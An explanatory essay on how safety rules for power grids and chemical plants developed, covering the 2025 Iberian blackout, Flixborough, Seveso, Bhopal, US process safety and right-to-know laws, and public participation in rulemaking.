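On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the collapse took about 90 seconds, and that operators needed 12 hours to restore the grid in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

In Ohio, voltage had fallen as the lines became overloaded, whereas in Spain it rose too high. Operators control voltage partly through *reactive power*, the part of an alternating current that builds up magnetic and electric fields in equipment instead of doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers it. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so other equipment has to absorb the excess. If a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises, and other generators may disconnect to protect themselves. Shedding load can then raise the voltage further,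 because the lines carry even less power. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, this was the first blackout in continental Europe's main grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage.

ENTSO-E's 49-member expert panel published its final findings in March 2026. ENTSO-E (2026) lists several interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, sudden drops in generator output, and the disconnection of generators in Spain.

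The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear plants. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, told the press that the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Both views contain some truth. Spanish rules generally had wind and solar plants keep their reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when a plant that was absorbing reactive power cut its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, which pushed the voltage up. Modern solar plants can adjust their reactive power to the voltage, but the rules did not require them to. In June 2025, Spain's regulator approved new rules that let them do this.

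### Solar farms and data centres

Solar farms, batteries and most new wind turbines connect to the grid through *inverters*, electronic devices whose settings determine how they react to a disturbance. A bad setting can have much the same effect as the relay at Niagara. In August 2016, a wildfire in California caused brief faults on nearby lines, and solar farms producing almost 1,200 megawatts stopped supplying power. Many of their inverters had wrongly detected a dangerous fall in frequency.

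NERC responded with alerts and guidelines, but similar failures followed, including two near Odessa, Texas, in 2021 and 2022. In October 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write binding standards for inverters, with the last due by November 2026. In July 2025 FERC approved one that requires inverters to keep operating through short disturbances. Existing equipment that physically cannot comply can get an exemption, so some of the risk will remain until owners replace that equipment.

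Large customers can disturb the grid too. In July 2024 a fault on a line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to their own backup power almost simultaneously. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand, and operators had to reduce generation to bring the voltage back down. NERC's standards applied to companies that generate and transmit power, not to customers like these. NERC issued an alert about large customers in September 2025, but its recommendations were voluntary. A 2025 Texas law requires new data centres and other very large customers to be able to cut their demand in an emergency.

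## Chemical plants: from Flixborough and Bhopal to process safety rules

Grid operators everywhere can apply the N-1 criterion because all grids work in much the same way, but chemical plants differ more from one another. In 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro works near Flixborough in eastern England. The plant was the only one in Britain that made caprolactam, the raw material for one kind of nylon, so a national code for caprolactam plants would have applied to a single factory.

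It would also have gone out of date quickly. Nypro started production in 1967 with a process based on phenol. By 1972 it had built an extension to raise capacity from 20,000 to 70,000 tons a year. The extension used a different process, in which air reacted with hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol. This "introduced a new dimension" in safety terms, according to the official inquiry, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975).

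Written standards covered the parts of a chemical plant, such as its pipes and pressure vessels, but a pipe that meets its standard can still carry the wrong liquid into a tank. Many of the worst accidents happened because substances that should have been kept apart came into contact, or because somebody altered a plant that had been safe. *Process safety* is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, as distinct from ordinary workplace injuries such as falls. It developed mainly as a set of methods that companies use to study their own plants, and governments later made these methods compulsory.

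### The bypass at Flixborough

Cyclohexane flowed through six reactors in a row, each 14 inches lower than the last. Only about 6% of the liquid leaving them had turned into other substances, and the rest went round again, so the plant had to keep a large amount circulating. The cyclohexane was at 155°C, far above its normal boiling point, and only pressure kept it liquid. If it leaked, much of it would immediately become a flammable cloud.

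On 27 March 1974 staff found a leak from a crack about six feet long in the steel shell of the fifth reactor. The next morning managers decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe and restart the plant. The reactor openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, so the bypass needed a bend at each end. A flexible steel *bellows* connected each end to a reactor.

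The staff correctly calculated that the pipe was wide enough and that a straight pipe of that size could withstand the pressure, but this pipe had bends in it. The pressure pushed on each end with a force of about 38 tonnes, in opposite directions and at different heights, which tended to turn the pipe. This put a sideways force of about 2.8 tonnes on bellows that were not designed to take any. The bellows manufacturer's guide clearly warned against this arrangement, but nobody looked at it. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor.

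Nobody on the site was qualified to see the problem. The works engineer had left early in the year, and the two most senior managers were chemical engineers with no training in mechanical engineering. The inquiry did not think anyone had knowingly taken a risk. The managers wanted to resume production and regarded the bypass as routine plumbing.

The bypass lasted two months. On Saturday 1 June the pressure rose higher than it had since the repair, though no higher than careful operators might allow, and the bypass broke. Calculations reported in The Chemical Engineer (2024) suggest that the bellows were likely to fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar. The safety valves were set to open at about 10.8 bar, so they could not have protected the bypass. The escaping vapour formed a cloud that exploded and killed 28 people. Eighteen of them were in the control room, which stood close to the reactors, as was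 normal at the time. Many more people would have been on site on a weekday.

Some experts argued that a nearby 8-inch pipe had failed first. The inquiry rejected this theory because it required a long series of unlikely events, but research into the theory showed that in a fire, a little molten zinc from galvanised wire can crack a stainless steel pipe.

### Controlling changes

The inquiry recommended that companies design, build and test every modification to the same standard as the original plant. It also proposed extending Britain's existing regulations on modifying steam boilers to other pressure systems that held hazardous materials.

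Companies now call the resulting procedure *management of change*. Before altering a plant, someone writes down the change and the reason for it. Engineers from each relevant field review it, and a named person approves it. The company then updates its drawings and instructions and trains the operators before restarting. A temporary change has an expiry date. Replacing a part with an identical one usually needs no review, which leaves staff time for the changes that matter. At Flixborough, the bypass would have needed a mechanical engineer's approval, and finding one would at least have delayed the restart.

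The crack in the reactor had itself come from an earlier change. Mundy (2024) explains in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* that staff had dealt with a small leak by spraying cooling water on the outside of the vessel. The water contained nitrates, which cracked the steel. Spraying water on a leak looks even less like an engineering project than fitting a pipe, so a company has to define "change" broadly. Even then, a review would have caught the danger only if a reviewer knew that nitrates could crack steel, and Nypro's managers did not.

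The inquiry thought such a combination of errors was very unlikely to happen again. It was probably right about that exact combination, but companies alter their plants all the time, and each alteration is a chance to make a different mistake.

### A hazard and operability study

Reviewers also need a way to find dangers nobody has thought of yet. In the 1960s the British company ICI developed the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP. A team that includes designers and operators goes through the plant's drawings one pipe or vessel at a time. The team states what each part should do, then combines *guide words* such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. For each combination, such as "no flow", the team asks what could cause it, what would happen next and whether the existing protection is good enough.

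Suppose a pipe feeds chemical A into a tank of chemical B at 1 kilogram a second. The two react on contact, and each kilogram of A releases 500 kilojoules of heat. The reaction therefore produces 500 kilowatts of heat, and the cooling water can remove up to 600.

The team might start with "more flow". If the valve on the pipe sticks open and the flow rises to 1.5 kilograms a second, the reaction produces 750 kilowatts of heat, 150 more than the cooling can remove. If the tank holds 5 tonnes, and warming each kilogram by 1°C takes 2 kilojoules, the temperature rises by 150 / 10,000 = 0.015°C a second, or nearly a degree a minute. A control system that works by closing the same valve will not help, because the valve is stuck, so the team might ask for a separate thermometer that closes a second valve.

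"No flow" can be hazardous, even though there is no reaction without A. If the pump stops while the cooling water keeps running, the tank gets cold. When an operator restarts the pump, A may collect in the tank without reacting. After half an hour the tank contains 1.8 tonnes of it. If the tank then warms up and all of the A reacts at once, it releases 900,000 kilojoules, enough to heat the 6.8 tonnes now in the tank by about 66°C. The team might decide that the pump should not start when the tank is below a set temperature.

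In the second case, the pump, valve and cooling system all work as designed once the pump is running again. An inspector who checked each against its own standard would find nothing wrong.

The method has limits. A team cannot recognise a dangerous reaction if nobody on it knows the chemistry. The team also usually assumes that the equipment is as strong as the drawings show. At Flixborough, considering "more pressure" might have led someone to ask whether the bypass could survive until the safety valves opened, but answering that question required an engineer who understood bellows. The results also apply only to the plant as the team studied it, so the study gradually becomes worthless if the company does not control later changes.

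### The Seveso directive of 1982

On 10 July 1976 a reactor at a factory near Seveso, north of Milan, overheated and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. The operators had left a batch unfinished for the weekend and switched off the stirrer. The usual explanation is that the steam heating the reactor had become hotter than normal because the rest of the plant was shutting down. The hot upper wall then set off a reaction at the surface of the unstirred liquid. Nobody died immediately, but about 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease. The authorities took about two weeks to start evacuating the worst-affected area.

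In 1982 the European Community adopted what became known as the Seveso directive. It applied to sites that held more than set quantities of dangerous substances. Their owners had to identify the possible major accidents and show the authorities that they had taken adequate precautions. The most hazardous sites also had to submit a written safety report, which is a form of safety case, and prepare for emergencies. The directive did not specify how to build a reactor. Britain applied it through regulations in 1984, with the help of a committee that the government had set up after Flixborough. Later versions added requirements on safety management and on building near hazardous sites.

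Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 grew out of a 1972 report, and Parliament was already considering the bill when the Flixborough plant exploded, though IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, also lists the act among the laws that followed the disaster.

Britain already had rules on storing flammable liquids, but they had achieved very little at Flixborough. Nypro stored more than 430,000 gallons there but had licences for only 8,500. The Department of Employment's inquiry found that the missing licences had no effect on the disaster, but it said a system that could produce such a result was useless.

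### Bhopal

Late on 2 December 1984, water entered a tank at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, in central India. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, or MIC, a very toxic liquid that reacts with water and gives off heat. Pressure from the reaction forced open a safety valve, and the gas spread through crowded neighbourhoods where people were asleep. The factory belonged to Union Carbide India, in which the American company Union Carbide held just over half the shares.

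Several protections should have prevented or reduced the release. Managers had shut down the tanks' refrigeration system months earlier. A scrubber for neutralising escaping gas was on standby and far too small for a release of this size. Workers had removed a section of the pipe leading to the flare, so the flare could not burn the gas. The water sprays did not reach the height where the gas was escaping.

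How the water got in is still disputed. Many workers and Indian investigators believed it leaked through valves while someone was washing out nearby pipes, because nobody had inserted a metal plate to seal off the tank. Union Carbide has long maintained that a disgruntled employee deliberately connected a hose to the tank, and consultants it hired supported this account in 1988. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former managers of the Indian company of causing death by negligence.

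Which account is right affects who was to blame, but the plant had the same weaknesses either way. One leak or one malicious act could kill thousands of people only because the factory stored so much MIC and had let its protections lapse. Switching off the refrigeration was a plant change that called for at least as careful a review as the Flixborough bypass did.

The factory also did not need to store so much MIC. The plant made MIC as an intermediate for the pesticide, so it could have produced smaller amounts as needed. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, had argued since the late 1970s that the best protection was to keep smaller stocks of hazardous material. This is the main idea of *inherently safer design*. Several companies reduced their stocks of toxic intermediates after Bhopal.

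Estimates of the death toll vary widely. Early official counts were between 2,000 and 4,000, and the Indian government later recognised about 5,300 deaths for compensation. In 2004 Amnesty International estimated that more than 7,000 people had died within days and another 15,000 in the years that followed.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Families needed proof to receive compensation, but many buried or cremated their dead without registering them, and others fled the city. Later deaths are even harder to count. A doctor usually cannot tell whether the gas, tuberculosis or smoking caused a person's fatal lung disease. Researchers can compare death rates in exposed and unexposed neighbourhoods over many years, but people move away, and India's medical research council ended its main follow-up study in 1994. Thousands of people almost certainly died in the first days, and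 the eventual total may be several times the official figure.

### The American rules

The American chemical industry responded to Bhopal before most of the government rules appeared. In 1985 the chemical engineers' institute and a group of companies founded a centre to publish guidance on process safety. In 1988 the main trade association adopted *Responsible Care*, a programme that began in Canada, and required members to follow its codes on process safety, pollution and several other subjects. Companies had reason to worry about each other's behaviour, since an accident at one could bring stricter laws for all.

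Congress passed a right-to-know law in 1986. In 1989 an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. Congress went much further in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, which required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to protect workers from chemical accidents and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to protect the public. The amendments also created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board.

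OSHA issued its process safety rule in 1992. It covers plants that hold more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or reactive chemical, or more than 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. A company must analyse its hazards by HAZOP or a similar method and update the analysis every five years. It must also control changes, maintain equipment, investigate incidents and audit its own compliance every three years. OSHA required the management methods that companies had developed but left the design of each plant to its owner.

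EPA's 1996 risk management rule also addressed risks to people outside the plant. Owners have to estimate how far a worst-case release could spread, plan for it and send EPA a summary. For plants in the strictest category, EPA based its accident prevention requirements on OSHA's rule, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

Both agencies decide which plants to cover mainly from lists of individual substances, a method poorly suited to hazards that come from combining them. In 2002 the Board published a study of 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled reactions. More than half involved chemicals that neither rule covered. EPA's list also left out ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that exploded in West, Texas, in 2013 and killed 15 people.

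Companies can also follow the required procedures badly. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers close to a hazardous unit. BP's procedure for managing changes applied to trailers, and the company had begun a review for one of them, but people moved in before the review was complete. The US Chemical Safety Board also found that BP had paid too much attention to its declining rate of ordinary injuries, such as falls and cut hands, which did not measure the risk of an explosion.

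The Board can make these findings because it looks for causes, whether or not anyone broke a rule. After a toxic release killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, for example, it identified postponed maintenance and poor communication among the causes. The Board is modeled on the NTSB and cannot fine companies or write regulations. It opened in 1998 and has since made more than 1,000 recommendations, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). Many later became company practice or state rules.

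### Have these measures worked?

Accidents that companies must report under EPA's rule fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, as Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* notes. This 45% drop is too large to be chance, but the rule did not necessarily cause it, because the same rule had been in force since the 1990s and plants may have closed, improved their equipment or reduced their stocks. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reports that its members' unplanned releases fell by 22% between 2017 and 2024, based on the companies' own figures.

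Studies of Responsible Care have the advantage of a comparison group, since many chemical companies never joined.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox (2000) | Toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities, 1987–96 | Members reduced emissions more slowly than non-members |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) | Emissions, weighted by toxicity, from members' plants and similar plants | About 16% higher at members' plants |
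| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) | Accidents at members' and non-members' plants | About 3 fewer a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction |

The last result implies that membership reduced accidents from about 4.3 a year per 100 plants to 1.3, a very large effect for a voluntary programme. Because companies chose whether to join, the researchers could not simply compare members with non-members. Instead, they based their estimate on outside pressures that made a company more likely to join. The estimate is valid only if these pressures did not affect accidents in any other way.

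The findings on pollution and accidents can both be right, because most pollution comes from normal operation. Suppose a plant emits 100 tonnes a year routinely and 1 tonne through accidents. Preventing 69% of the accidental releases cuts emissions by about 0.7 tonnes, while a 16% rise in routine emissions adds 16 tonnes, so the plant has fewer accidental releases but pollutes more overall.

Companies also often had more to gain from preventing explosions than from reducing emissions that the law allows. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment, stops production and leads to lawsuits, so preventing one can pay for itself. Reducing legal emissions often costs money and brings the company little in return. King and Lenox blamed the association's failure to punish members that neglected the codes, which let polluting companies join and benefit from the programme's reputation. The association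 began to require independent certification in the 2000s, so these results may not apply to the programme today.

### EPA's rule and the Board in late 2026

EPA's rule changed little for its first twenty years, but the agency has since rewritten it with each change of administration. In January 2017, after the explosion in West, Texas, EPA added several requirements. It repealed most of them in 2019, before companies had to comply with the main ones. In March 2024 it restored and extended many of them, with most deadlines in May 2027. On 24 February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed reversing much of the 2024 rule. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) said the final version was still expected later that year. Until EPA issues it, the 2024 rule and its deadlines stand.

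One dispute is about inherently safer design. The 2024 rule requires existing refineries and chemical plants to study safer technologies and alternatives, and some of them must adopt at least one practicable measure. The proposal would require a study only for new processes, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). EPA argues that such studies work best while a process is still being designed. Changing a design does cost less than rebuilding a plant, but an existing plant can often store less of a dangerous chemical without rebuilding anything, as companies did after Bhopal. Exempting existing processes would also leave out the plants that people already live near.

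The other main dispute is about third-party audits, which the 2024 rule requires in some cases after an accident. EPA has proposed either abolishing the requirement or keeping it for ten years, but only for plants with two reportable accidents in five years.

EPA estimates that its proposal would save companies about $235 million to $242 million a year. That averages roughly $21,000 for each of more than 11,000 facilities, although large plants would account for most of the savings. The regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website lists, as one aim, removing burdens where no specific data show that the requirements reduce accidents. But the main requirements have never been in force nationally, so there cannot be national data on their effects. Accident records from New Jersey and Contra Costa County, California, would be better evidence, because both have required reviews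 of safer technology for years.

Critics of the proposal also have a problem with evidence. They often cite an estimate that 177 million Americans live in the "vulnerability zones" of hazardous plants, as in The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters*. These zones show how far a severe release could reach, but not how likely one is or how much the 2024 rule would reduce the risk.

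The Board called the proposed rollback "a significant step backwards", but it may close before it can investigate the results. President Trump's budget for fiscal 2027 would give it no money, on the grounds that it duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA, although those agencies mainly look for violations. On 26 May 2026 a tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Soon afterwards a House committee considered cutting the Board's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reports that the committee instead approved $14 million.

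Congress has not set the Board's full-year budget. A stopgap law keeps federal agencies at their 2026 funding until 11 December, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Steptoe reported on 20 November that talks on funding after that date had stalled.

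## How neighbours, workers and the public gained a say

People who live beside or work in a hazardous plant bear most of the danger, but engineers, insurers, companies and officials wrote nearly all the rules for boilers, bridges, wiring and chemical plants. Neighbours and workers have influenced such rules mostly by protesting, using information that companies had to disclose, or taking part in official procedures.

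### The Paris gasometer

In 1822 the engineer Antoine Pauwels built a gasometer in central Paris to store gas for lighting. A typical gasometer was an upside-down bell that floated in a basin of water and rose as gas filled it. If the bell tilted, gas could escape under the rim. Fressoz writes that Pauwels' gasometer was the largest in the world and ten times bigger than those in London. An English engineer told the House of Commons that the gasometer "must be virtually ungovernable".

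Influential neighbours campaigned against Pauwels's gasworks in the press, with support from several scientists at the Academy of Sciences. They argued that something so polluting and possibly explosive did not belong among houses, and they feared for their property values. But the previous government had authorised the gasworks and Pauwels had already built it, so removing it would have meant paying him substantial compensation. The government compromised by making safety rules that required monitoring devices, rods to guide the bell as it moved, and materials that would not burn.

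The neighbours had wanted the gasometer removed, but the rules only made it safer. The rules were national, so they also made it lawful to install gasometers, including very large ones, in cities across France. Fressoz argues that a safety standard can legitimise a hazard as well as reduce it. Once the rules existed, an owner could answer objections to a gasometer in a residential district by showing that it had the required rods.

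A standard that makes each installation safer can increase the total danger. If the rules halved the risk from each gasometer but led companies to build three times as many in cities, the expected number of urban explosions would rise by half. Fressoz does not have the figures to show whether this happened. London's experience suggests that gas companies would have built in cities anyway. Companies there had no such rules and stored gas in huge sacks and old beer barrels. London got a board to oversee gasworks only in 1872, seven years after an explosion killed 12 people. The French rules therefore probably made Parisians safer than they would have been with no rules, but less safe than they would have been under the ban the neighbours wanted.

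Neighbours sometimes had some power even after a factory gained legal approval. *Paying to Pollute*, a study of French chemical works between 1800 and 1850, describes how manufacturers had to compensate people for pollution damage. The cost of compensation and expert assessments led some manufacturers to reduce their emissions or move, while others tried to control local politics.

### The enginemen's demand

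The French boiler rules of the 1820s treated workers as the main cause of explosions. The men who ran the engines objected that the locked valves and melting discs took away their control.

Fressoz cites an 1852 account by a steamboat mechanic who thought that explosions depended mainly on who had authority on board. Captains had ordered him to do things he knew were dangerous. Because the passengers' lives depended on him, he wanted the power to refuse reckless orders and insist on repairs. A locked valve could stop an engineman from raising the pressure, but the owner kept the key and could still neglect maintenance.

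French workers' newspapers also demanded more power for workers, stricter rules and harsher penalties for negligent employers. Fressoz sees support for their view in how explosions rose and fell with the economy. In good years, owners pushed their boilers harder and postponed repairs. But more boilers would also have been running in those years, so the pattern does not show how many explosions an engineman could have prevented by refusing an order.

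American regulators are still debating a version of the mechanic's demand. EPA's 2024 chemical accident rule requires plants in the strictest category to let a qualified operator shut down a process that could cause a catastrophic release. These plants must also let other knowledgeable employees recommend a shutdown and give workers a way to report hazards anonymously. In February 2026 EPA proposed removing these requirements. It argues that plants' operating procedures already cover emergency shutdowns and that workers can already report violations to the government, with legal protection against retaliation.

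EPA said in 2024 that the shutdown provision created no new authority, so removing it might change little legally. But an operator who stops a process costs the company money immediately, and a written right makes that decision easier to defend. EPA estimates its changes to employee participation would save about $11 million a year, or roughly $1,000 for each regulated facility. A right to stop work also helps only if workers can recognise the danger. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off customers but did not realise they needed to.

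### The right-to-know law of 1986

After Bhopal, many Americans wanted to know which chemicals nearby plants held. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires companies to report hazardous chemicals they store above set amounts. The reports go to a state commission, the fire department and a *local emergency planning committee*, whose members include officials, firefighters, health workers, journalists, community groups and plant owners. Companies must also report sudden releases immediately.

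Each committee must write an emergency plan, review it every year and give residents information about chemicals in their area. Many may not be doing this. In a 2023 survey that EPA cites, 2,554 committees were active and about 1,236, nearly a third of the total, were inactive or of unknown status.

Reporting a chemical does not ensure that the people who need to know about it understand the danger. The company in West, Texas, had reported its ammonium nitrate before the 2013 explosion, but the volunteer firefighters who responded did not know it might explode. Twelve of the 15 people killed were emergency responders.

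The act also created the *Toxics Release Inventory*, a public database of pollution from individual plants. For most listed chemicals, a plant with at least ten employees must report if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The plant tells EPA how much of the chemical it released into the air, water and land, and how much it sent elsewhere as waste. The inventory does not limit these releases, but its supporters expected publicity to pressure companies to reduce them.

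### Did publishing the figures reduce pollution?

EPA first released the data in 1989. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied how journalists and investors reacted. Newspapers and magazines were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. Hamilton measured investors' reactions by *abnormal returns*, the difference between a share's actual price change and the change expected from its usual relationship with the market. If a share normally moves by the same percentage as the market but falls 0.5% on a day when the market falls 0.2%, its abnormal return is −0.3%.

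Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day its figures were published. For a company worth $1.5 billion, that would be less than 0.3%. The loss was still statistically significant, so the figures evidently contained information that was new to investors. They may have expected the worst polluters to face lawsuits, clean-up costs or stricter regulation.

Residents seem to have learned from the inventory too. In 1998 EPA extended it to several other heavily polluting industries, whose figures became public in 2000 (Moulton, Sanders and Wentland). Sanders found that the new data changed households' beliefs about local pollution, although earlier studies had found no effect on their behaviour.

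None of this shows that plants polluted less. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, Bui notes that most research on the inventory had looked at share prices. But in 1997 Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. The incentive differed between industries. According to *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance*, investors penalised chemical companies for increases in emissions but did not reward them for reductions, and did the opposite with electric utilities.

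EPA reported that releases fell by about 43% in the inventory's first eleven years. But other pollution laws also became stricter in that period, and the figures come from the companies, which may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. For example, a plant that handles a million pounds of solvent and assumes that 2% evaporates would report 20,000 pounds. If it lowered its estimate to 1% the next year, it would report 10,000 pounds, even though nothing at the plant had changed.

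The reporting thresholds can also make reductions look larger than they are. A plant that uses 10,500 pounds of solvent and releases half of it reports 5,250 pounds. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it releases 4,950, a real reduction of 6%, but it no longer has to report, so its releases seem to have fallen to zero.

In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from EPA's air monitors. For several chemicals, companies reported large reductions, but the monitored concentrations did not fall by a similar amount. The inventory probably encouraged some companies to pollute less, but the drop in reported releases does not reliably show how much.

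Monitors at the edge of a plant avoid part of this problem because they measure what is in the air. Communities in Louisiana spent years demanding tighter limits on the petrochemical plants around them. In 2024 EPA issued a rule for more than 200 plants, requiring such monitors for six chemicals and repairs when emissions were too high. According to Mother Jones' *Trump is unraveling a hard-won rule to reduce toxic pollution* (2026), President Trump gave more than 50 plants two-year exemptions in 2025 and issued 20 more in July 2026. EPA then said it would propose a new version of the rule that autumn.

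### Who can take part in writing the rules?

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before they adopt it, and the comments can change the rule. In 2022 EPA proposed requiring most plants to have a third-party audit only after two accidents in five years. Largely because of the comments, the 2024 rule required an audit after a single accident. Other commenters objected to a requirement that plants ensure their community had a warning system, so EPA instead required plants to work with local responders on a system.

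Companies can take part much more easily than neighbours can. EPA's 2026 proposal ran to 42 dense pages in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. EPA asked people to sort their comments under 17 headings and initially gave them 45 days. It also held an online hearing that started at noon on a Tuesday, and gave each speaker three minutes. Written comments counted as much as spoken ones, so someone who was at work could still contribute, but they would have had to understand the proposal first.

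EPA also asked for evidence that the 2024 requirements prevented accidents, but neighbours rarely have such evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* describes a 2025 meeting at which EPA repeatedly asked the group and its partners for proof that the rule should stay. Companies hold most of the relevant records, and the rule's main requirements had not yet taken effect. A comment campaign in which thousands of people sign the same letter shows that they care about a rule, but it seldom provides this kind of evidence.

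A member of a standards committee has a vote, which a commenter does not, but serving takes even more time. For recent editions of the National Electrical Code, each panel has had to answer about 220 proposals on average. A tenants' representative who spent 15 minutes on each would need 55 hours just to read them. A manufacturer can pay an engineer to do this. The limit on each group's votes stops manufacturers from outvoting everyone else, but does not help tenants find someone who can judge a test of a circuit breaker. Scientists from the Academy supported the Parisians who opposed Pauwels, but most neighbours of a factory have no such allies.

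### Accident scenarios and security

Neighbours also need to know what could go wrong at a plant. Companies send EPA worst-case estimates that include how many people a chemical release could reach. EPA planned to put these estimates on the internet, but security officials warned that terrorists could use them to choose targets, and in 1999 Congress restricted access.

The Justice Department concluded in 2000 that combining facts that were already public could help criminals pick a target. EPA found the same year that disclosure would probably make accidents less frequent and less severe. Under the resulting compromise, people can read paper copies of the scenarios in federal reading rooms. Each person may see the scenarios for 10 facilities a year, plus those for any facility whose danger zone reaches the area covered by the local emergency committee where they live or work.

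The exception for local plants lets neighbours see the scenarios that matter most to them. But EPA says that even large states have few reading rooms, and that these are generally not close to the communities at risk. The limit of 10 a year also makes it very hard for a journalist or researcher to compare plants nationally, because one person would need more than 1,100 years to see the scenarios for all 11,510 facilities.

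The 1999 law does not restrict other information in companies' risk plans, such as the names of chemicals and past accidents. EPA has changed its policy on this information repeatedly:

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Plants must give hazard information to anyone who asks, within 45 days |
| 2019 | EPA repeals this requirement, citing security |
| 2024 | Plants must answer requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles; EPA also opens an online data tool |
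| 2025 | EPA removes the tool |
| 2026 | EPA proposes to restore the tool without its map and end plants' duty to answer requests |

Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Moves to Redo Chemical Disasters Safety Protections* blames industry pressure for the effort to remove the tool. EDGI, a group that tracks changes to government environmental data, argues in *RMP Public Comment May 2026* (2026) that removing the tool made it harder to comment on the 2026 proposal, because people could no longer see what EPA wanted to change. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda still lists the changes as a proposal. EPA also asked for comments on permanently taking the tool offline.

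The evidence that disclosure helps attackers is thin. EPA cites researchers who found records of 84 deliberate attacks and similar incidents at chemical and petrochemical sites. Their database contained no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant after the 1970s. This record does not prove that publishing accident scenarios would be safe, since the government has kept them off the internet for most of the time the public has had access to it. But EPA also says the Toxics Release Inventory has made information about plants and their chemicals easily available without increasing security risks, and that the agency knows of no new data linking disclosure of risk plans to crime.

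EPA nevertheless proposes to remove the map for security reasons and let people search only by county or facility name. Attackers could still find a plant's address elsewhere, but residents could easily miss a plant a mile away if it was across the county line and they did not know its name.

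## What the histories have in common and where they differ

The Parisians who campaigned against a huge gasometer in 1822 got national safety rules by the next year. Britain's factory boilers were exploding about once a week in the 1860s but weren't regulated until 1902. The table compares how long rules took in each case. Numbers in brackets are years after the technology came into wide use, and "binding" means a government required compliance.

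| Technology | In wide use | First written rule | First binding rule | Who wrote the first rules | What prompted them | Best measure of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers, France | About 1838 | 1823 (15 years before) | 1823 (15 years before) | Academy of Sciences | Explosions abroad, worried neighbours | About 6 explosions a year per 10,000 boilers in the 1860s, as in Britain |
| Factory boilers, Britain | 1817 | After 1854 (37) | 1902 (85) | Steam users, then insurers | Frequent explosions, fear of state inspection | About 2 explosions a year per 10,000 insured boilers, against 6 for all boilers |
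| Railway bridges, US | 1840s | 1873 (about 30) | 1884 (about 40) | Railways' engineers | Builders whose work railways could not check, then a collapse in New York | None that separates rules from better materials |
| Electrical wiring, US | About 1880 | By 1882 (2) | By 1896 in Boston (16) | Fire insurers | Fires in mills | Deaths from electric current fell from over 1,000 a year to about 400 between the mid-1970s and 2000, partly because of the code |
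| Power grid, US | By 1965 | After 1968 (3) | 2007 (42) | Utilities | Blackouts of 1965 and 2003 | None, because large blackouts are too rare |
| Chemical plants | About 1950 | 1960s (10 to 20) | 1982 in Europe (32) | Chemical companies | Hazards that equipment standards missed, then Flixborough and Seveso | An estimated 69% fewer accidents among members of a voluntary US programme |

Several of these dates are judgments. Boilers count as widely used once one country had thousands of them. By Fressoz's figures, Britain had reached that point by 1817 and France reached it in about 1838. Large petrochemical plants spread around 1950, and 1965 is the year of the first great blackout.

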